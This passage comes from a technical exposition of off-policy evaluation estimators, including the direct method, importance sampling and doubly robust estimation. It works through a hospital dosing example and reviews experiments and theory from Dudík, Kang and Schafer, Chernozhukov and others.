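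*Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* (2026) examines a related problem, estimating treatment effects with a fitted outcome model. In its simulations with few informative observations per coefficient, the usual formula gave standard errors that were too small because the model overfitted. When there was no true effect, tests based on them were significant up to 18% of the time. Bootstrap intervals covered the true effect about as often as intended.

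Refitting doesn't remove the bias, though. For the model that ignores the dose, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.91 to 0.94, far from the true value of 0.80. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that the intervals are correct in large samples if the records sufficiently cover the target policy's actions and the model has no built-in bias. If the model is regularized, the interval covers the value the model converges to, which can differ from the true policy value. They also warn that intervals from small samples tend to be too narrow. With only one record, every resample is identical and the interval is a single point. *Novel g-computation algorithms for time-varying actions with recurrent and semi-competing events* (2026) found in simulations of medical treatments that the bootstrap got the standard errors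 right for every estimator, but intervals around the biased estimators contained the truth less than 95% of the time.

Even when a direct estimate is close to the true value, its standard deviation can understate its error. On 10,000 records from the fashion retailer ZOZO, Park and colleagues used gradient boosting and got an estimate of 0.0039, when the true value was 0.0042. This was the closest estimate of any method they tried; IS gave 0.0046. But its standard deviation was only 0.00005, so an interval of two standard deviations either way would have missed the true value.

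### Fitting the model for the target policy

An analyst who can't make the model right everywhere can at least make it fit best where the target policy will act. Weighted regression does this by multiplying each record's squared error by its importance weight, choosing $\hat q$ to minimize

$$\sum_i \rho_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)^2.$$

When the model is a single constant, as in the example, the solution equals the self-normalized IS estimate, which is 0.80 with the expected counts. The large bias is gone, but the standard error rises from 0.008 to 0.028, and the analyst needs the propensities again.

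Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on the model's form. If the model can represent the truth, the fit converges to it even without weighting. If it can't, weighting makes the fit converge to the best approximation for the cases that matter rather than for the training data. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove this for a broad family of flexible models as well as simple ones, extending a result that Shimodaira published in 2000. They also cite experiments in which weighting affected a deep neural network only early in training.

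Park and colleagues tested weighting on a data set of 1,484 proteins, where each action is a guess at a protein's location in the cell and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. When the logging policy was right 20% of the time, weighting cut the RMSE of a linear reward model from 0.181 to 0.075. When the logging policy was right 80% of the time, weighting cut the RMSE from 0.474 to 0.209. IS with exact propensities was still more accurate, with an RMSE of 0.041 in the first case and 0.010 in the second.

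Malmir and colleagues avoid propensities by training a classifier to tell logged ads from those the candidate policies would have shown. They use the ratio of its predicted probabilities as the weight. In simulations with little overlap, weighting reduced the direct method's average error in the policy values from 7.2% to 2.7%. With high overlap, it slightly increased the error, from 1.6% to 1.9%. On live advertising traffic, it reduced the error from 14.1% to 11.6%, but IS with weights from the same classifier had an error of only 4.1%. But the weighted direct method picked the best of five nearly tied policies 40% of the time, compared with 24% for IS. A bias that all the candidates share doesn't affect their ranking, but it would matter to a hospital that compares a policy's estimated value with a fixed threshold.

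The weights can also help choose between fitted models. Jain and colleagues trained neural networks without weights and used the weights only to decide when to stop training, which gave lower error over the target policy's actions than deciding without them. Errors on the training records were a poor guide at every size they tried, because each record had influenced its own prediction. Cross-validation was much better, and a formula they derived to correct for that influence was better still.

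### Regressing on the propensity

Zhu's estimator, nonparametric weighting, uses the propensities without dividing by them. For each record, the analyst multiplies the reward by the target policy's probability of the recorded action. A smooth curve $\hat f$ then predicts this product from the logging policy's probability of the action. The estimate adds up the curve's values for all the actions in each context and averages over contexts:

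$$\hat V_{\text{NW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \hat f\big(\pi_b(a \mid x_i)\big).$$

In the example, cautious doses have a propensity of 0.9 and an average product of $0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.38$, while bold doses have a propensity of 0.1 and an average product of $0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.42$. A curve through both points gives a total of $0.38 + 0.42 = 0.80$. Zhu shows that plain IS amounts to fitting a straight line through the origin. That line gives 0.72 for cautious doses and 0.08 for bold ones, which also add up to 0.80 although both values are badly wrong. A curve that fits the data more closely can give a less noisy total.

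This estimator had a lower RMSE than IS on eight of the nine data sets. Zhu also tested a version that subtracts a reward model's predictions and then smooths what is left, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects a reward model with weighted errors.

When Zhu added random errors to the propensities, the RMSE of IS on the largest data set, of handwritten letters, rose from 0.070 to 0.319, while that of nonparametric weighting stayed near 0.035. The worked example shows why. If the analyst believes that doctors give the bold dose 20% of the time instead of 10%, the two points move sideways, but their heights still add up to 0.80, whereas IS gave 0.64 with the same mistake. But if the analyst assumes that doctors choose the dose by coin flip, both doses have the same propensity, so the curve has the same height for both, and the estimate drops to 0.77.

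Zhu's test also favored the method because the logging probabilities were random numbers unrelated to the context, so the recorded actions were not confounded with the outcomes. Records from doctors who avoid the bold dose in patients with kidney disease would be a harder test, because wrong propensities could then put patients with very different risks at the same point on the curve. Zhu adds that the curve does not account for rewards that can only be 0 or 1, and that the method is mainly for problems with few actions.

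## The doubly robust estimator: how the two parts combine

The direct method can be badly biased, but the records contain evidence of the bias. For each recorded patient, the analyst knows what the reward model predicts for the dose that patient got and also what actually happened. The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the direct method's estimate and adds an importance-weighted average of the model's errors:

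$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\rho_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)}_{\text{correction}}\Big].$$

With the same weights $\rho_i$ as in importance sampling (IS), the second part estimates the direct method's bias and subtracts it.

The reward model that ignores the dose predicts a safe rate of 0.925 for everyone. It predicts 832.5 safe outcomes among the 900 cautious doses, and there were 855, a surplus of 22.5. It predicts 92.5 among the 100 bold doses, and there were 70, a shortfall of 22.5. The two errors cancel when unweighted, which is why the model looked fine on the records. Weighting the cautious doses by 0.444 and the bold doses by 6 gives a total error of $22.5 \times 0.444 - 22.5 \times 6 = -125$, or $-0.125$ per record. The estimate is therefore $0.925 - 0.125 = 0.80$,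 which is the true value.

### Why one correct model is enough

Suppose the analyst fitted the reward model $\hat q$ and the propensities $\hat\pi_b$ on other data, so that both are fixed as far as these records are concerned. In context $x$, the expected value of one record's term is

$$\begin{aligned}&\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\,\hat q(x,a) + \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid x)}\,\big(q(x,a) - \hat q(x,a)\big) \\ &= \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\Big[\hat q(x,a) + \frac{\pi_b(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid x)}\,\big(q(x,a) - \hat q(x,a)\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

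Subtracting the true mean, $\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)$, and averaging over contexts gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ a \sim \pi_e}\Big[\big(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)\big)\Big(1 - \frac{\pi_b(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The first factor is zero if the reward model is right, and the second is zero if the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues point out that neither has to be right everywhere, as long as at least one is right for each context and action that the target policy can produce. Both older methods are special cases of the formula. It becomes plain IS if the reward model always predicts zero, and the direct method if the weights are all zero.

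The worked example shows all four combinations. The wrong reward model ignores the dose, and the wrong propensities put the probability that doctors give the bold dose at 20% instead of the true 10%.

| Reward model | Assumed chance of a bold dose | Direct method | Plain IS | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the dose | 10% (correct) | 0.925 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
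| Correct | 20% | 0.80 | 0.638 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the dose | 20% | 0.925 | 0.638 | 0.869 |

In the last row the expected estimate is above the hospital's threshold of 0.85, and with 1,000 records the unsafe policy would pass nearly nine times in ten. The bias formula gives the same result:

$$0.4 \times (-0.025) \times (-0.125) + 0.6 \times 0.225 \times 0.5 = 0.069.$$

Almost all of this comes from the bold dose. The model's estimate for that dose is too optimistic by 0.225, and the dose's weight is 3 instead of 6, so the correction removes only half of the error.

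Because the DR bias is a product of the two models' errors, it shrinks quickly as both models improve. Suppose the analyst halves the reward model's errors, so that it predicts safe rates of 0.9375 and 0.8125, and halves the error in the bold dose's weight by assuming a 13.3% chance of that dose. The direct method's bias shrinks from 0.125 to 0.063, and the IS bias from $-0.163$ to $-0.090$. The DR bias shrinks from 0.069 to 0.017, a quarter of what it was.

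The correction can also be used to test the reward model. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero under any weights, even wrong ones, so a correction far from zero means that the model is wrong. In the last row of the table, the correction is $-0.056$ with a standard error of 0.016, so the analyst would know that the estimate can be trusted only if the propensities are right. A correction near zero is weaker evidence that the model is right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

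### What happens to the variance

When the propensities are correct, the variance of one record's term has the same three parts that Tang and Wiens gave for IS, except that the residual $q - \hat q$ takes the place of $q$ in the middle one:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{x}\big[v(x)\big]}_{\text{patients}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_b}\big(\rho\,(q(x,a) - \hat q(x,a))\big)\big]}_{\text{actions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b}\big[\rho^2\sigma^2(x,a)\big]}_{\text{outcomes}}$$

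A good reward model can therefore remove the noise from which doses the doctors happened to choose, but not the noise from which patients arrived or how they responded.

| Estimator, correct propensities | Action part | Outcome part | Standard error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IS | 1.284 | 0.764 | 0.045 |
| DR, model ignores the dose | 0.167 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| DR, correct model | 0 | 0.764 | 0.028 |

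Even with the bad model, which ignores the dose, DR removes most of the action part. In the set of records where doctors happened to give 110 bold doses instead of 100, plain IS gives 0.838, DR with the bad model gives 0.786, and DR with the correct model gives 0.80. The unsafe policy would pass in about one in twenty sets of records using DR with the bad model, compared with one in seven using plain IS.

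The reward model doesn't have to be accurate to remove this noise. A model that predicts 0.68 for everybody is wrong by 0.27 about the cautious dose, yet it brings the action part to zero. The weighted error is then 0.12 for both doses, so it no longer matters how many patients got each dose. The value 0.68 is the best constant baseline that Jeunen and Gupta derived, since DR with a constant reward model is the same as their baseline estimator.

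For a target policy that always takes one particular action in each context, the action part simplifies to the average of

$$\frac{1 - \pi_b(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\,\big(\hat q(x,a) - q(x,a)\big)^2.$$

The formula multiplies the reward model's squared error for an action by 9 if doctors chose that action 10% of the time, and by 99 if they chose it 1% of the time. The formula for plain IS has $q^2$ in place of the squared error, so subtracting the reward model's predictions helps only if they are closer to the truth than zero is.

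### Two uses of the name

People use "doubly robust" for two different benefits, protection against a wrong model and less noise. A hospital with old charts has to estimate both the propensities and the reward model, and may get either wrong. DR protects it if only one of them is wrong. A website that randomizes its own recommendations has the exact propensities on file, so IS is already unbiased, and so is DR with any reward model. The benefit DR can offer the website is a less noisy estimate.

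Rearranging the formula makes the second use easier to see:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i r_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) - \rho_i\,\hat q(x_i,a_i)\Big].$$

The first sum is plain IS. The second averages to zero when the propensities are correct, and it tends to be negative for sets of records where the first sum is too high.

The two benefits need separate evidence. An experiment with exact propensities can show that DR is less noisy than IS, but it can't show what happens when the propensities are wrong. Most of the early experiments in machine learning used exact propensities.

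### From survey sampling to machine learning

The formula comes from survey statistics. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman studied estimators that predict the answer of every household in the population, then add the prediction errors of the sampled households, weighted as in Horvitz and Thompson's estimator. Dudík and colleagues trace their estimator to this work and illustrate it with a survey to which some people don't reply. Age, sex and income can be used to predict who will reply or what those who don't would have answered, and the combined estimate is unbiased if either prediction is accurate.

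Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao applied the idea to incomplete medical and social data in 1994, in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors Are Not Always Observed*. They added a prediction term to a weighted estimator, so that records with missing values still contributed information. Statisticians call this method augmented inverse probability weighting. In 2001 Murphy, van der Laan and Robins applied it to rules for treating patients, and Dudík and colleagues noted in their 2014 paper that their own formula is a special case of the 2001 one. Bang and Robins, in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (2005), said the approach was attractive because it gives the analyst two chances instead of one to reach a valid conclusion.

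From 2007 onward, researchers also used the method in online advertising to estimate the effect of new features. In 2011, Dudík, Langford and Li extended it to policies in contextual bandits. Their analysis does not assume that either model is correct, and it holds for any number of records. Earlier work had mostly studied what happens as the number of records goes to infinity, or had relied on modeling assumptions. Their 2011 formula covered only target policies that always take the same action in a given context, but the 2014 version also covers randomized policies, such as the hospital's.

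### The experiments of 2011 and 2014

For their main test, Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification data sets into bandit problems. They trained a classifier on half of each data set and treated it as the target policy. On the other half, a simulated logging policy guessed a label uniformly at random, and the estimators saw only whether that guess was wrong. Because the data sets contain every true label, the classifier's actual error rate was known. The reward model was linear. They repeated the logging step 500 times, with these root mean squared errors:

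| Data set | Plain IS | Direct method | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| Glass | 0.194 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Letter | 0.049 | 0.213 | 0.030 |
| Optdigits | 0.023 | 0.175 | 0.023 |
| Page-blocks | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Pendigits | 0.015 | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| Satimage | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.019 |
| Vehicle | 0.062 | 0.281 | 0.058 |
| Yeast | 0.099 | 0.193 | 0.076 |

The abstract slightly overstates the improvement by calling it uniform. DR beat IS on seven data sets, tied on one and lost narrowly on pendigits, a set of handwritten digits. The linear model was poor there, with the direct method's error at 0.208. The experiment also scored mistakes as 1 and correct labels as 0, and plain IS is equivalent to predicting zero. That prediction is hard to beat when the classifier is rarely wrong. The direct method's error was nearly all bias on every data set.

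The gains were larger when the researchers used the estimates to train a new classifier. They filled in the missing scores for the labels the logging policy had not guessed, then ran two standard learning algorithms on the completed data. With one algorithm, the error rate on optdigits, another set of handwritten digits, was 64% using IS and 9% using DR. On the letter data, it was 93% and 61%. IS fills in a zero for every untried label, which makes that label look like a perfect choice for the example, while DR fills in the reward model's prediction.

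A second experiment used real visits to an internet portal. The data covered about 3.9 million browser identifiers in March 2010, with an average of 23.8 visits each. The researchers drew samples that over-represented certain kinds of users and used each estimator to estimate the overall average. DR reduced the RMSE by 13.6% on average compared with IS, and its advantage was clearest in small samples.

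The propensities were exact in both experiments, but the 2014 paper added a case where they were only nearly exact. In July 2011 a search engine randomized whether a web link, a news item or a movie item appeared at the top of the page, and logged approximate probabilities. The researchers first estimated the value of the logging policy, which they knew. With the true value scaled to 1, the average estimate over ten subsets of the data was 0.995 for IS, 1.213 for the direct method and 0.974 for DR. The standard deviations of IS and DR were almost the same, at 0.041 and 0.039. Dudík and colleagues suspect that the reward model was too inaccurate to help much, and that the imperfect log gave DR a slight bias.

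The paper's last experiment evaluated a policy that keeps learning while it acts, a news article classifier that retrained every 15 articles. The method accepts or rejects logged records to simulate the sequence the policy would have seen, and applies the DR formula to the rejected records as well. With a well-chosen setting, its RMSE was 0.0089, compared with 0.0179 for a method that used only the accepted records and 0.0329 for the direct method. Accepting records too freely raised its RMSE to 0.0946, and almost all of that error was bias.

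### The lowest possible variance

How much noise could a better estimator still remove? For a one-step problem, Narita and colleagues write the limit, called the semiparametric efficiency bound, as

$$\sigma^2_{\min} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \frac{\pi_e(a \mid x)^2}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\,\sigma^2(x,a) + \big(v(x) - V(\pi_e)\big)^2\Big].$$

In large samples, no estimator that converges to the right answer with normally distributed errors can have a variance per record below this bound. The bound's two terms are the outcome part and the patient part from above, so an estimator reaches the bound only if it eliminates the action part. DR does this when its reward model converges to the truth. In the example, the bound is 0.764, which gives the standard error of 0.028.

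The direct method with the model that ignores the dose has a variance of only 0.07, but the bound doesn't apply to it because it converges to the wrong answer. In the example, the direct method with one safe rate per dose does attain the bound, as does IS with propensities estimated from simple counts. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) notes that statisticians have long known of efficient estimators that are not doubly robust. According to the paper, DR's advantage is that it can attain the bound with machine learning models even when the analyst knows only that their mean squared error shrinks fast enough.

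The bound also limits what better modeling can achieve. If doctors gave the bold dose to 1% of patients instead of 10%, the lowest possible standard error with 1,000 records would be 0.087. The hospital could get below that only by collecting more records.

### Cross-fitting

The proof above assumed that the analyst fitted both models on other data. This matters because a flexible model can partly memorize the outcomes it was trained on. Suppose the charts contain enough detail to tell patients apart, and the model that predicted 0.925 for everyone now moves each prediction halfway toward the outcome recorded for that patient and dose. This halves the recorded errors, and so halves the correction. Although the propensities are correct, the estimate comes out at 0.86 and the unsafe policy passes. If the model memorized every outcome, there would be no errors left to correct, and DR would reduce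 to the direct method.

Cross-fitting solves this. The analyst divides the records into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, and computes the DR terms for the fifth. The analyst repeats this for each part and averages all the terms, so no record influences the predictions its own outcome is compared with. Setting half of the records aside for fitting would also solve the problem, but the estimate would then average terms from only the other half instead of from every record.

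*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) made cross-fitting a standard part of the method and showed that even very slight overfitting can bias the estimate. In its example, a model's predictions move toward the recorded outcomes by a fraction that shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The model becomes extremely accurate, but the bias it causes shrinks slightly more slowly than the standard error and eventually dominates it. In the paper's simulation, two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

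Narita and colleagues tested it on mobile-game advertising by the Japanese company CyberAgent. The company had randomly assigned each ad display to one of two algorithms that chose the ad's design, so the researchers could use one algorithm's log to predict the other's click rate and compare the prediction with the actual rate. The table gives the RMSE as a fraction of the actual click rate.

| Estimator | Exact propensities | Estimated propensities |
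|---|---|---|
| Plain IS | 0.729 | 0.725 |
| DR, no cross-fitting | 0.651 | 0.655 |
| DR with two-fold cross-fitting | 0.562 | 0.566 |

Cross-fitting helped about as much as adding the reward model. Still, a typical error of 56% is large. Some of that error may come from the comparison values, because the target algorithm's log had only about 2,700 displays for each campaign and time period.

### How fast the models have to improve

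In practice both models are somewhat wrong, and they improve as records accumulate. The bias formula shows how good they have to be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi_e)\big| \le \big\|\hat q - q\big\| \cdot \big\|1 - \pi_b/\hat\pi_b\big\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean square over the target policy's actions. Suppose the two errors shrink like $n^{-\varphi_q}$ and $n^{-\varphi_\pi}$. The bias then shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(\varphi_q + \varphi_\pi)}$, while the standard error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The bias becomes negligible by comparison if

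$$\varphi_q + \varphi_\pi > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The product of the two models' errors has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. This happens if each error shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, or if one shrinks more slowly but the other shrinks fast enough to compensate. Chernozhukov and colleagues derived this condition for a model in which a treatment shifts the outcome by the same amount for everyone. They point out that the errors of flexible models usually shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ because of regularization.

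As an illustration, let both errors shrink like $n^{-1/3}$ and set all the constants to 1.

| Records | Standard error | Bias of the direct method | Bias of DR, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

With more records, the direct method's bias goes from about three standard errors to ten, and its intervals become narrower and less likely to contain the true value. The DR bias goes from a third of a standard error to a tenth. Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with random forests. The uncorrected estimator was badly biased even though the outcome depended smoothly on a few variables, which should have made the case easy. The corrected estimator was centered on the truth. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) also shows, in simulations of average treatment effects, substantial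 bias and distorted intervals for estimators without this kind of correction.

The rate condition is stricter than the condition for double robustness. If the reward model is misspecified and the estimated propensities converge to the truth at rate $n^{-1/3}$, the DR estimate still converges to the right value, but its bias can shrink more slowly than its standard error. One correct model is therefore enough for consistency, but an ordinary confidence interval is generally valid only if both models converge to the truth. However, if the propensities are known exactly, the estimate has no bias, and a poor reward model only makes the interval wider.

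### Whether another method could do better

DR is hard to improve on when an analyst knows nothing about the two fitted models except how large their errors might be. For three standard quantities, including how strongly a treatment and an outcome vary together among people with the same context, Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* that no method can then have a better worst-case error, up to a constant factor, than a one-step correction of the DR type. If the analyst also knows that the true functions are smooth to a certain degree, more elaborate corrections can do better. But those corrections depend on the smoothness assumption, while DR works with any prediction software.

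*Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves the same kind of result for average treatment effects, including weighted averages like those in policy evaluation. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the theory to any quantity that is linear in an unknown function, as the policy value is in $q$. For the constant-effect model that Chernozhukov and colleagues used, *It's Hard to Be Normal* (Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that the standard correction has the best possible rate when the unexplained variation in treatment is normally distributed. For other distributions, a better rate is sometimes possible.

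Gu (2025), in *Open Problem*, objected that these results don't settle the matter for real machine learning models, because they treat a model's error as a single number. Part of the error would remain with unlimited data, because the model is too simple, and part comes from having limited data. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, answered the question for the constant-effect model. Call the two parts $a_\mu$ and $s_\mu$ for the outcome model and $a_\pi$ and $s_\pi$ for the treatment model. The standard guarantee limits the bias to about $(a_\mu + s_\mu)(a_\pi + s_\pi)$. The best any method can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

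$$a_\mu a_\pi + \min\{a_\pi s_\mu + s_\pi^2,\ a_\mu s_\pi + s_\mu^2\}.$$

If both models are flexible enough to represent the truth, so that $a_\mu = a_\pi = 0$, and their remaining errors are 0.2 and 0.02, the standard guarantee is 0.004 and the best possible one is 0.0004. Hu and Simchi-Levi conclude that an analyst should choose the two models together, because combining the most accurate model of each kind may not give the most accurate final estimate. Their result assumes that a treatment has the same effect on everyone, so it does not yet cover the hospital's case, where the bold dose may be much riskier for some patients than for others.

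## Wrong reward models and large weights

Bang and Robins (2005) recommended doubly robust (DR) estimators for routine use, arguing that the bias would be small if either model was nearly right. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested DR with both models nearly right, and it did much worse than the outcome regression alone.

### Kang and Schafer's example

The task was to estimate the average of a quantity $y$ in a population where half of the values are missing. This is a simple kind of off-policy evaluation, in which the logging policy measures some people and the target policy measures everyone. Each simulated person has four traits, $z_1$ to $z_4$, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The traits determine both the quantity and the chance of measuring it:

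$$y = 210 + 27.4z_1 + 13.7(z_2+z_3+z_4) + \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr(\text{measured}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_1-0.5z_2+0.25z_3+0.1z_4}}.$$

The true average of $y$ is 210, but the average among the people measured is 200. The analyst sees only distorted versions of the traits, such as $e^{z_1/2}$ and $(z_2+z_4+20)^2$, and uses them in a linear regression for $y$ and a logistic regression for the propensities. Both models are wrong but look good. In one sample, the linear regression explained 81% of the variation in $y$, and each model's linear predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct ones.

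When both models were wrong, the RMSE with 1,000 records was 1.72 for regression alone, 12.10 for self-normalized importance sampling and 157.21 for the doubly robust (DR) estimator. DR's RMSE was only 12.96 with 200 records, so more data made it worse. Very large errors in a few samples account for most of the 157, but DR's median error was also the largest, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for regression. When only one of the two models was wrong, DR did well, with an RMSE below 1.8.

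Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and traced the worst result to a single person. That person's weight should have been about 39, but the fitted logistic regression made it 17,068, and the DR estimate came out at −2,213. They also reversed the roles, so that the analyst had $y$ only for the people who were unmeasured in the original. These are the RMSEs that follow from their figures:

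| Both models wrong, 1,000 records | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Self-normalized IS | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| DR | 84 | 3.4 |
| DR with a weighted regression | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The 84 differs so much from Kang and Schafer's 157 because it depends on a handful of samples, and a thousand repetitions are too few to measure it well.

Regression did well in the original version because its errors for the unmeasured people happened to nearly cancel. As Kang and Schafer explained in *Rejoinder* (2007), the linear model's predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes. The errors for the measured people followed a similar pattern, so weighting those errors could do little to improve the estimate. In the reversed version the errors didn't cancel, and regression had a bias of about 5.

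An analyst with real data can't tell which version is closer to the truth. Robins and colleagues say that no estimator is guaranteed to perform well when the weights vary this much, and that Robins warned in 2000 that regression might be preferable in such cases. Tan, in *Comment* (2008), considers DR an improvement on weighting rather than on regression, which makes the result less surprising.

The last row of the table shows a safer way to combine the two models. The analyst fits the regression by least squares, weighting each record by one over its propensity. If the regression includes a constant, the weighted errors add up to zero, so the DR correction disappears and the estimate is an average of predictions. A logistic model for a 0/1 outcome, fitted with the same weights, keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. Robins and colleagues think staying within that range matters more than exact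 unbiasedness when the weights are highly variable.

Kang and Schafer recommend plotting the regression's errors against the fitted propensities. In Tan's variant of their simulation, where the regression extrapolated badly, this plot showed the problem. Adding a flexible function of the propensity to the regression lowered its RMSE to 1.27 with 1,000 records.

### Poor overlap

Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, varied the overlap and the models separately. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 500 patients, with a treatment whose effect was exactly 1 for every patient. The table below gives the RMSE when about 40% of patients received the treatment. In the poor-overlap setting, 36% of patients had a chance of treatment below 5% or above 95%.

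| Estimator | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DR, both models correct | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| DR, wrong propensity model | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| DR, wrong outcome model | 0.14 | 2.11 |
| DR, both models wrong | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| IS, correct propensity model | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Regression alone, correct | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Regression alone, wrong | 0.40 | 1.09 |

With good overlap, DR needed only one correct model. With poor overlap, DR with a correct propensity model and a wrong outcome model had an RMSE twice the size of the effect, and did worse than IS or the wrong regression alone. Its bias was only −0.07, so the error was almost all noise. The outcome model has to extrapolate for the kinds of patients who rarely got a treatment, and the records of those who did get it have the largest weights, so the worst prediction errors tend to be weighted most heavily. Replacing the correct propensity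 model with the wrong one cut the RMSE from 0.47 to 0.24 because the wrong model's weights were less extreme.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking overlap first and, if it is poor, estimating the effect only for patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. Leaving out patients with estimated propensities below 5% or above 95%, which is called trimming, reduced the 2.11 to 0.19. But their simulation favors trimming because the treatment has the same effect on everyone, so leaving patients out doesn't change the right answer. A hospital will also apply a new dosing policy to the patients who were left out of the estimate.

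Yang and colleagues used DR on records of 1,060 patients with uterine fibroids and estimated that removing the uterus improved a quality-of-life score by 4.93 points more than removing only the fibroids. When they gave more weight to patients who might have had either operation, the estimate fell to 3.55. They suspect the estimates differ because the effect varies between groups of patients. In *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (2023), Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues show that trimming also removes double robustness. They propose a correction that restores it and still estimates the effect for the original population.

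### When a reward model adds noise

If the propensities are known, a bad reward model can't bias DR, but it can make DR noisier than using no model at all. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, prove that when rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the variance of DR is within $1/n$ of

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho^2\,(r-\hat q(x,a))^2\big].$$

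With large weights this term dominates. For a 0/1 outcome with true rate $p$ and prediction $m$, the squared error averages

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-m)^2] = p(1-m)^2 + (1-p)m^2 = p + m(m-2p).$$

Plain IS is the case $m=0$, where the average is $p$. A prediction between 0 and $2p$ makes the term smaller than in plain IS, and a prediction above $2p$ makes it larger. So a model that predicts more than twice the true rate of a rare harm can make DR noisier than plain IS.

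Suppose the new policy would give every patient a dose that causes a cardiac arrest in 1 patient in 100, and that doctors gave this dose to 10% of patients. With 1,000 records, the standard errors are:

| Predicted harm rate | Standard error of the estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain IS) | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.0099 |
| 0.02 | 0.0100 |
| 0.05 | 0.0106 |
| 0.10 | 0.0131 |
| 0.30 | 0.0293 |

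Even a perfect model hardly helps, because nearly all the noise comes from which patients happen to be harmed. An analyst who adds extra copies of the harmful cases to the training data without adjusting the predictions afterwards can easily get results like those in the lower rows.

As with the hospital's safe rate, the choice of scoring affects the standard error of plain IS. If the analyst scores safety as 1 and flips the predictions to match, plain IS's standard error rises from 0.010 to 0.094, while DR's standard errors stay the same. DR would then look far better than plain IS in every row.

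With few records, DR can also lose to the direct method (DM) with the same bad model. In the hospital example, DR with the model that ignores the dose has a variance of 0.931 per record. The direct method has a variance of 0.069 and a bias of 0.125, so the two have equal RMSE at

$$n = \frac{0.931-0.069}{0.125^2} \approx 55.$$

With 50 records, the RMSE is 0.130 for the direct method and 0.136 for DR. But the direct method would still approve the unsafe policy almost every time, compared with about a third of the time for DR.

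### Fitting the reward model to reduce DR's variance

Ordinary regression picks the reward model that best predicts the recorded outcomes. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, pick the one that gives DR the lowest variance. For a target policy that always takes one action in each context, the analyst takes a separate set of records with known propensities and chooses $\hat q$ to minimize

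$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{a_i=\pi_e(x_i)\}\;\frac{1-\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)^2}\;\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)^2,$$

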